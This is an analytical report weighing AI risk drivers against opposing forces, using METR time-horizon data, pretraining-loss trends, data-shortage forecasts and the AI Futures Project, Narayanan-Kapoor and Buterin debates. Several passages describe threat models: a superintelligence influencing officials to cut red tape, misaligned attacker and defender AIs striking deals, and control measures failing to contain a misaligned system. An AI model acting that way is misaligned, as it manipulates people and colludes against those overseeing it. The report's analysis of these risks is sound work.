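# AI risk drivers and the forces that oppose them

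## What counts as a risk driver, an opposing force and evidence for one

A *risk driver* is a trend that, if it continues, makes serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) more likely or larger. Most arguments that AI is dangerous concern such trends more than the systems already in use. For example, models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grow more capable every year, and AI does a growing share of the research behind the next ones. Harmful uses, such as breaking into computer networks, are getting cheaper. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) are acting with less supervision, and developers are racing one another.

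An *opposing force*, also called a "countervailing dynamic" in the literature, is a process that slows a risk driver or reduces the harm it does. Some opposing forces are deliberate, such as laws. Others arise without anyone trying to make AI safer, such as when chips run short or customers stop buying. The danger a driver poses depends on its strength relative to the forces opposing it, which can differ for each driver.

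### Brakes and offsets

An opposing force can slow a risk driver or reduce the harm it causes. For example, the growth of car traffic is a risk driver for pedestrian deaths. A fuel shortage is a *brake* because people drive less, which slows the growth in traffic. A speed limit is an *offset* because people make just as many trips, but fewer pedestrians die. In AI, a chip shortage that slows the training of new models is a brake, and faster repair of software flaws is an offset to AI-assisted hacking.

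*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. Its "capability-modifying" interventions change which AI capabilities exist and who can get them, while "adaptation" reduces the harm with both held fixed. The paper compares these to two kinds of climate policy, cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

The framework traces harm from the development of a capability, through its spread and use, to the first harmful event and the wider damage. In spear phishing, for example, criminals send fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient. A developer can decline to build a model that writes such emails well, or restrict who may use it. Once criminals have the model, a company can still make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that a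 successful theft yields less.

Whether something counts as an opposing force depends on the driver, so the driver has to be identified first. For example, a filter that stops a model from answering questions about dangerous viruses slows the trend towards easier biological misuse, but not the growth of AI capability.

Brakes and offsets also fail in different ways. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on capability weaken as training gets cheaper, because more organisations, including smaller ones, can then build a given model, and a regulator would have to watch them all. Offsets avoid that problem but leave the driver growing, so a defence that was adequate last year may not be adequate now.

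### Where the method comes from

This way of setting forces against each other comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose force-field analysis lists the forces that drive a situation towards a change and the forces that restrain it. His *Frontiers in group dynamics* (1947) describes "quasi-stationary" social equilibria, in which a group's habits can stay steady because opposed pressures cancel out, and shift once either side weakens. A low rate of harm is therefore poor evidence that a driver is harmless, because an opposing force may be holding the harm down and may not last.

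AI capability is far from equilibrium, though, so Lewin's picture has to be supplemented with systems theory, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another over time. A reinforcing loop feeds growth back into more growth, as interest does in a savings account. AI that helps to build better AI may be such a loop. A balancing loop pushes a quantity back towards some level, as a thermostat does. *Leverage Points*, by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, argues that the strength of a balancing loop matters relative to the disturbance it has to correct. A heater that is strong enough in October, for example, may be too weak in January. Similarly, the length of a delay matters relative to the speed at which the system changes. Meadows saw more leverage in slowing a system down, so that technologies and prices can keep up with it, than in wishing the delays away. In this report's terms,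 a brake gives offsets more time to work.

### Four measures of the drivers

A comparison of this kind needs numbers for the driver. Four quantities come up repeatedly in the debate over how fast AI is advancing.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and that public estimates had typically been too high.

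*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Cheaper hardware explains part of such price drops, so they overstate the gain from algorithms alone, but Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

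*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a vast body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

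loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average and a probability of one contributes zero, so a lower average is better. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" are other names for this average.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a common yardstick for developers and published the company's own results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

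The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers cut text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes scores hard to compare between companies.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, proposed it to express AI performance in human terms. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

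A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do every two-hour job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, and agents do worse on messier work.

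The growth rate of the time horizon is more trustworthy than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR revised its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

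### Why a one-sided list misleads

A list of drivers alone leaves out how people react to them. Pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Bernardi and colleagues cite this as an example of a society adapting to a new technology. Extrapolating from the early years would have predicted far more deaths than occurred.

Lists of limits go wrong for a similar reason, because they assume that developers won't change their methods. Mowshowitz points out that, on OpenAI's published figures, pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over much of the same period, by METR's revised estimates, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. The gains came mostly from the later stages of training, so someone watching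 only pretraining loss might have concluded that progress had stopped.

This is a *bypass*: the driver continues because developers substitute another input for the one that is limited. (The flat stretch may partly reflect OpenAI's choices about where to spend effort, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.)

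A growth curve alone cannot show whether growth will level off. The early part of a curve that levels off looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For this reason, METR does not fit such curves to time horizons. Evidence for a ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the supply of data or electricity, or what happened when a law took effect.

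### Four tests and four grades

Four questions help to separate an opposing force that works from one that merely sounds plausible.

1. Is the effect observed, or only predicted?
2. Does it act on this driver? A power shortage that delays new data centres does little about criminals who use models that already exist.
3. Is it large compared with the driver's growth?
4. Can developers, users or attackers bypass it?

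The answers determine which of four evidence grades applies. The road example shows what each grade requires, with the speed limit as the opposing force and rising traffic as the risk driver.

- *Strong*: a measured effect of a size comparable to the driver, and not yet bypassed. Traffic doubles, but the limit halves the deaths per mile and motorists have found no way round it.
- *Partial*: a measured effect that is small, temporary or local. Deaths fall in the one town that enforces the limit.
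- *Weak*: a model, forecast or intention without a measured effect. The transport ministry announces a limit and publishes an estimate of the lives it will save.
- *Contradicted*: the predicted effect is absent where it should have appeared. The limit has been in force for years, and deaths per mile have not moved.

A force with a weak grade may still turn out to be powerful, since many forces are too new for anyone to have measured them. "Contradicted" is a worse grade, because it means someone has looked for the effect and found evidence against it. A force that worked until developers found a substitute gets "partial" at best, since its effect was temporary. For an offset, the size test compares the reduction in harm with the extra harm from the driver.

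### A delay and a slower rate

The size test is the easiest to get wrong, because a delay and a lower growth rate can look alike for the first few months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles at that pace grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year.

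If one force stops all growth once for six weeks (about 1.4 months), a quantity that had been doubling every 3.6 months will at any later date be 2^(−1.4/3.6), or about 77%, of what it would have been. If a different force instead stretches the doubling time to 7 months, roughly METR's measured average for 2019 to 2025, yearly growth drops to 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold.

| Time elapsed | No opposing force | One six-week delay | Doubling every 7 months |
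|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10× | 7.7× | 3.3× |
| 2 years | 102× | 78× | 11× |
| 3 years | 1,024× | 785× | 35× |

In under three months, the slower rate holds the driver back as much as the delay does, and the gap keeps widening after that. The delay makes every milestone six weeks late, while the slower rate nearly doubles the wait for each one. A six-week halt every year would lengthen the average doubling time only from 3.6 months to about 4.1, and reaching 7 months through halts alone would mean stopping for almost half of each year. These figures assume that growth stops completely during a halt. If research continues and only the release waits, the effect on the driver is smaller.

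A wrong estimate of the driver's own rate makes the comparison just as unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made that January. The long-run trend implied that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Despite the very wide uncertainty, from 5.3 to 66 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. An opposing force that seemed adequate against the old trend would also have needed reassessing.

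The main drivers and the forces against them pair up as follows.

| Risk driver | Main opposing force | Brake or offset |
|---|---|---|
| Models grow more capable as developers train them on more data | Shortage of training data | Brake |
| Developers use ever more computing power | Limits on chips and electricity; local opposition to data centres | Brake |
| Sales and investment pay for further growth | Market saturation and slow adoption | Brake |
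| AI does more of AI research | Limited computing power for experiments | Brake |
| Cyberattacks get cheaper | Defensive uses of AI | Offset |
| Biological misuse gets easier | Need for practical skill; screening; model safeguards | Both |
| Agents act with less supervision | Unreliability, human oversight and legal liability | Both |
| Developers race one another | Law and agreed slowing | Brake |

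## Three views of how the forces balance

People who agree on what drives AI risk, and even on what opposes it, still disagree about which forces are stronger. Some expect AI to speed up its own development until the opposing forces can't keep up. Others think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits AI's effect on the world however capable it becomes. A third group thinks the opposing forces can be strong enough, but only where people build them.

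### The drivers outrun the forces

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the first view as a scenario with two endings, in which developers either race on or slow down. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year at the time, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, expects *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human help.

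The loop matters because a driver whose growth rate keeps rising eventually overtakes an opposing force that grows at a fixed rate, even a fast one. In a made-up example, the driver takes 12 months to double at first, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The opposing force starts at the same size and doubles every 6 months. For about five years the force pulls ahead, until it is some eleven times as large as the driver. The driver then doubles faster than the force and catches up a little after the eighth year. By the tenth year, its calculated size grows without limit.

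In reality, some limit must eventually stop this growth. But someone who checked in year five would have found the defence far ahead and had little reason to worry. The argument also depends on how long each doubling takes. If every doubling took 12 months, the driver would never catch up.

Two things might keep the doubling time from shrinking. AI research needs computing power to test ideas, and ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allowed for both when calculating how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers for the company to progress about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR had just estimated.

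A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn take research labour and *experiment compute*, the computing power that a laboratory spends on testing ideas. Cotra used a simple version of the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and gave the two equal weight:

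speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows only as fast as it used to, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra put the present labour multiplier at roughly ten, with wide uncertainty. This is equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, which Cotra doubts Anthropic could have achieved by hiring any number of people.

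By this estimate the two brakes are strong, since making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. But progress still doubled, and much of the extra labour comes from AI models, which improve as progress speeds up. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. That result depends heavily on the acceleration compounding, which requires better models to add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

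Four days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all six authors now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so that opposing force could still change the outcome.

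Besides self-acceleration, the case rests on the claim that capable systems find ways around obstacles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the general argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can predict that they will lose, but not which moves will beat them. Likewise, people's failure to think of a way around an obstacle is poor evidence that a far more capable system couldn't find one. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect such systems to end up with goals that nobody intended, because developers train them rather than writing their goals in directly. They want an international ban on building such systems.

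This argument is hard to test because it does not depend on any particular bypass and concerns systems well beyond today's. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a more specific version, in which a superintelligence bypasses bureaucracy by influencing officials to cut red tape.

The same essay also explains why offsets might fail. Defensive AI helps only if it is on the defender's side. People working in ordinary computer security can usually assume this about their tools, such as spam filters, but an intelligence agency has to worry that its own employees work for the enemy. If the attacker's and the defender's AI systems are both *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, they might strike a deal with each other. The AI Futures Project concedes that defence might still work if only some systems are misaligned.

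### Bottlenecks and adaptation set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the best-known case for the second view. The word "normal" could mislead, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because it changes the world only when people use it.

The path from the laboratory to the wider economy has four stages, and something limits the speed of each. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage and a way to measure progress in it.

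| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The last stretch of development; reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
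| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Herding is the least familiar of these limits. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. If so, a large increase in AI-written research might add less than its volume suggests.

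At the product stage, a high test score may mean little. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that a lawyer's job isn't answering bar exam questions. Products also fail in places where their makers did not test them. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

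Failures like this make adopters cautious, and their caution slows the technology's development. Developers of self-driving cars needed road data to make the cars safer, but could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer. This process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever AI has to learn by doing and mistakes have serious consequences.

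Adaptation is even slower, because it often requires many people to change at once. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems this causes are obvious.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to the claim that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug invented by an AI still has to go through clinical trials. This is why the original essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement, which is central to the AI Futures Project's argument. It is also why they were puzzled when people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 adopted their view. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop growing, so their thesis is neither supported by a weak model nor refuted by a breakthrough. In a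 footnote, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. One of their four lines of research is measuring progress towards self-improvement, and their first tests, in a project named CRUX, suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research. The essay sorts opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main route to safety. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously, and treat existing professions and rules as fixed constraints that technology must fit.

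Kapoor and colleagues want people to recognise the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects and also to ask whether they can safely be eased. When someone predicts that AI will soon cure most diseases, a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but ask whether trials could safely be faster, for instance by moving some testing onto computers. They want to remove some of the bottlenecks that their own forecast relies on. If reformers succeed, AI's benefits will arrive sooner, and some of its disruption probably will too.

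### The case for resilience

Slow adoption does nothing to stop misuse, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without retraining staff or getting a regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that misuse depends instead on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. They think society can tilt this balance by investing in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

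The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. It has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such chokepoint. The core techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To restrict access, a government would have to license models, limit downloads, and tighten the rules whenever capabilities advanced. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

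Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet brought self-spreading worms, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years and became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

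They also say governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires a legislature to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to act on what they learn. The US federal government is not good at this, and it can much more easily issue an emergency order aimed at a few AI companies. This is a weak point in the second view, because while bottlenecks arise without anyone's effort, resilience against misuse has to come from institutions that, by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, have mostly failed to provide it.

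### The AI Futures Project replies

The AI Futures Project wrote *Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in 2025 as a reply to the original *AI as Normal Technology*. The group says its biggest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, which it expects to produce models capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. It also contests six specific claims, beginning with slow adoption. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, while its doctors open ChatGPT on their own and ask whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. The group also cites a chatbot built into a major social media site, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took the chatbot down briefly and then restored it, and people went on asking it factual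 questions.

Governments, armed forces and the AI laboratories themselves are the adopters that matter most in the AI Futures scenario. For self-improvement, only the laboratories have to adopt AI. They face little regulation, their staff are expert users, and they can use a new model before anyone else has it. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not hold it back.

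In its reply, the AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson of self-driving cars. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so AI needed two decades because it learns inefficiently from data. The Project sees no reason why this inefficiency should be permanent, or why AI's learning efficiency should stop improving at the human level. In this report's terms, efficient learning would be a bypass around the need for slow, risky experience. A reader commenting on the essay made the good objection that teenagers may start with abilities that evolved over a very long time, so their few hours at the wheel are only part of their training. The comparison shows that a brain with that history can learn fast, but not whether AI can match it.

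They also disagree about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They consider nuclear war uncertain in a different way. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. It compares the argument to the reasoning of people who dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020 because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a good argument against inaction, but it can't show how much caution a given risk deserves.

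Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point. In their guide, they say it mostly doesn't address their argument, because the two sides disagree even about what they disagree on. They also think it treats having access to AI as the same as using it. Most doctors who use AI do so for fairly safe tasks, such as transcribing notes, and a second opinion from an unreliable tool can still catch errors.

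Some of the dispute goes away when each driver is considered separately. Slow adoption could effectively limit job losses and other economic disruption, which require thousands of organisations to change how they work. It does little to slow research inside a laboratory and nothing to slow a criminal. The AI Futures Project is most persuasive about the laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the wider economy. The remaining dispute is whether a laboratory that had automated its own research could then overcome the barriers in the wider economy.

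### The forces work where people build them

Supporters of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities, argue that competition doesn't produce a slowdown even if every company would prefer one, because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and changes little overall. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, makes this argument and adds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. The signatories, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

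The statement requests the option to slow down but doesn't call for anyone to use it yet. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses more on offsets. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. In the essay's hypothetical 2042 pandemic, buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus after a software update, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home when they test positive. The outbreak dies out within two months. This response works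 without preventing the virus from appearing or ordering people indoors, but it depends on filters and detectors developed years earlier.

Buterin aims each part of the slogan at a rival strategy. One is to spread AI widely with little thought for defence. He replies that when attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, and of a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. Another is to accept central control for the sake of safety, but the central authority can itself be the source of the danger. Armed forces, for example, are among the likeliest to build dangerous AI, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. A third is only to slow technology down, which favours whoever cheats most. Buterin grants that slowing can work for a time, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but not forever.

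The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligence within several years. They argue that good defences may take decades to build, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technologies. Buterin's first answer is legal liability for users, for the companies that supply and develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. A power company that might have to pay for the damage after an AI hijacked its systems would have a strong reason to secure them.

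If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a lock into every industrial AI chip, but not into ordinary laptops. Each locked chip would stop working unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the signers could not quietly exempt one country's army.

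The design handles cheating better than a promise to slow down would. But rival governments would have to agree on the signers, and chips companies had already installed would lack the lock. Buterin also accepts that a pause would only provide more time, because he thinks a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation would have to be ready by then.

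Bernardi and colleagues say that to get such defences ready, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice, measure whether it worked, and start again. They also use the word "resilience" for the capacity to keep doing this. They expect some adaptation to happen by itself, but not enough.

A society can fail at any of these steps. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, even though the cause was simple. AI's part in a given harm is often indirect, so people may notice it late. Even when they do, agencies may lack the money or staff to respond, and countries may fail to coordinate. The delay does permanent damage if a harm is hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of sudden mass unemployment, which could destabilise a country so badly that it struggles to adapt.

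To address the time problem, they propose giving defenders a head start. Developers can release a model in stages so that others have time to prepare. Governments can also pay for defensive uses of the best models while attackers can get only weaker ones. This depends on the gap between the best models and freely available ones, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate at a few months.

Supporters of this third view disagree mainly about central power. Pacing needs a strong authority, or at least a strong agreement. Narayanan warns that many defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power, which makes society less resilient, and Buterin shares some of that worry. The AI Futures Project's doubt is about control measures. It sees them as a way to buy time while AI is near human level, and does not expect them to contain a misaligned superintelligence.

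Past successes in adapting to new technology, such as making roads safer, show that deliberate effort can work. They are weaker evidence that it can work fast enough for AI, which, unlike cars, is doubling in capability every few months.

### Where the views part

Four questions separate these views, and the pairs of drivers and forces can help to answer each of them.

One question is whether developers can substitute one input for another when something runs short. The AI Futures Project's view depends on their being able to. If a shortage of data or chips has slowed capability growth and nobody has found a way around it, AI's self-acceleration has at least one limit that greater capability has not removed. The pairs on training data and on chips and electricity test this, as does the pair on AI research, where the scarce input is compute for experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends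 less on the answer, because most of the limits they rely on are outside the laboratory.

Another question is whether defence improves as fast as offence. Both the case for resilience and Buterin's programme depend on it doing so. The pair on cyberattacks is the most direct test, since attackers and defenders can use the same models and a repair can reach millions of computers quickly. Defence is harder in biology, because protecting people takes longer than patching software. Neither pair can show what happens when the defender's own AI is misaligned.

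The views also differ on whether adoption will stay slow. Evidence on market saturation is directly relevant if it covers how much people use AI and for what, as well as how many have tried it. The pair on autonomous agents adds a sharper test, which is whether users hand over consequential work while agents are still unreliable. If they do, caution slows adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

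The third view depends most on whether institutions act in time. The pair on law and agreed slowing tests this for the race between developers, while the ones on biological misuse and autonomous agents test it for screening rules and liability. Signed statements show that people want constraints on developers, but evidence that these exist would be a rule or agreement that changed what a developer did.

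## Does a shortage of training data slow capability growth?

A shortage of training text has not slowed capability growth so far. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. A shortage could therefore slow growth, and researchers have been forecasting one since 2022. But developers had more usable text than the first forecast assumed, and they found ways to improve models without adding more. A narrower shortage, of data about work whose success is hard to check, may last longer.

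### Why bigger models need more text

A model stores what it learns in *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. A developer with more compute can therefore build a bigger model, train it on more text, or do both. Putting everything into one wastes compute, because a huge model can learn only a little from a small amount of text, and a tiny model can't store most of what a huge amount of text contains.

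Hoffmann and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the best balance is around 20 tokens for each parameter. Parameters and tokens should then grow together, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute:

tokens ∝ √compute

A developer with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text.

Many developers *overtrain*, which means training a smaller model on more text than the balance calls for. The model ends up somewhat worse for the compute spent on training, but its smaller size makes it cheaper to run every time a customer uses it. Meta overtrained its Llama 3-70B model roughly tenfold, to about 200 tokens per parameter. Overtraining uses up the available text sooner.

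### How Epoch AI made its forecast

In *Will we run out of data?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) compare the world's stock of public human-written text with developers' growing use of it. They estimate the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to train on and counts good text more than once, because a model can learn from several passes through the same material.

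They then projected the size of training datasets in two ways and combined the results. One projection extended the past growth in dataset size. The other estimated how much text each year's largest model would need, given the expected growth in compute. Together they gave an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

A simplified calculation shows how the two projections differ. In *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, O'Brien (2024) reported that training datasets were growing about 2.5-fold a year and compute about fourfold, and that Meta said it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens of text. A dataset of that size in mid-2024, growing 2.5-fold a year, would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027, a little over three years later. Under the square-root rule, fourfold growth in compute only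 requires the text to double each year, so the dataset would reach the same total in late 2028.

If training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 100 trillion tokens lasts until mid-2026, and a stock ten times as large lasts only about two and a half years longer, until about the start of 2029.

Overtraining matters more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers kept to 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which they expected in 2028. Fivefold overtraining would bring full use of the stock forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. In their simple model of revenues and costs, overtraining by as much as a hundredfold might be the most profitable choice.

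The forecast's window opened only in 2026, so it is too early to call it wrong. But Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations allows a rough check. That is less than one five-hundredth of the run that would use up the stock. By the square-root rule, a model of that size needs about 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 trillion if Anthropic overtrained it a hundredfold. Both figures are well below 300 trillion. (The 20-token balance applies to models that use all their parameters on every token, and other designs need a different ratio, so the true figures could differ a good deal.)

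The forecast assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing quickly. At Anthropic, better algorithms seem to have produced much of the improvement expected from larger runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, says Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run. If he is right, public text could last years longer than the forecast implies.

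### What the loss curves show

If a shortage of training data were holding developers back, improvements in pretraining loss should shrink. Without enough new text to learn from, each model would be only slightly better than the last at predicting text it had not seen.

OpenAI's loss curve instead steepened in 2026. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out one unreleased model. The lines break in February 2026, and the second, at 0.156 a year, is roughly seven times as steep as the first. The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

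The steep stretch calls for caution because it covers less than a year and, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI itself admits the test sample is small. The sample also consists of code, and Toby Ord has objected that newer models might have improved more at code than at anything else because they train on more of it than older models did. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* is somewhat reassuring on this point. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores rose and fell together closely, and using one set rather than another made little difference to the results. However, these models came from companies other than OpenAI.

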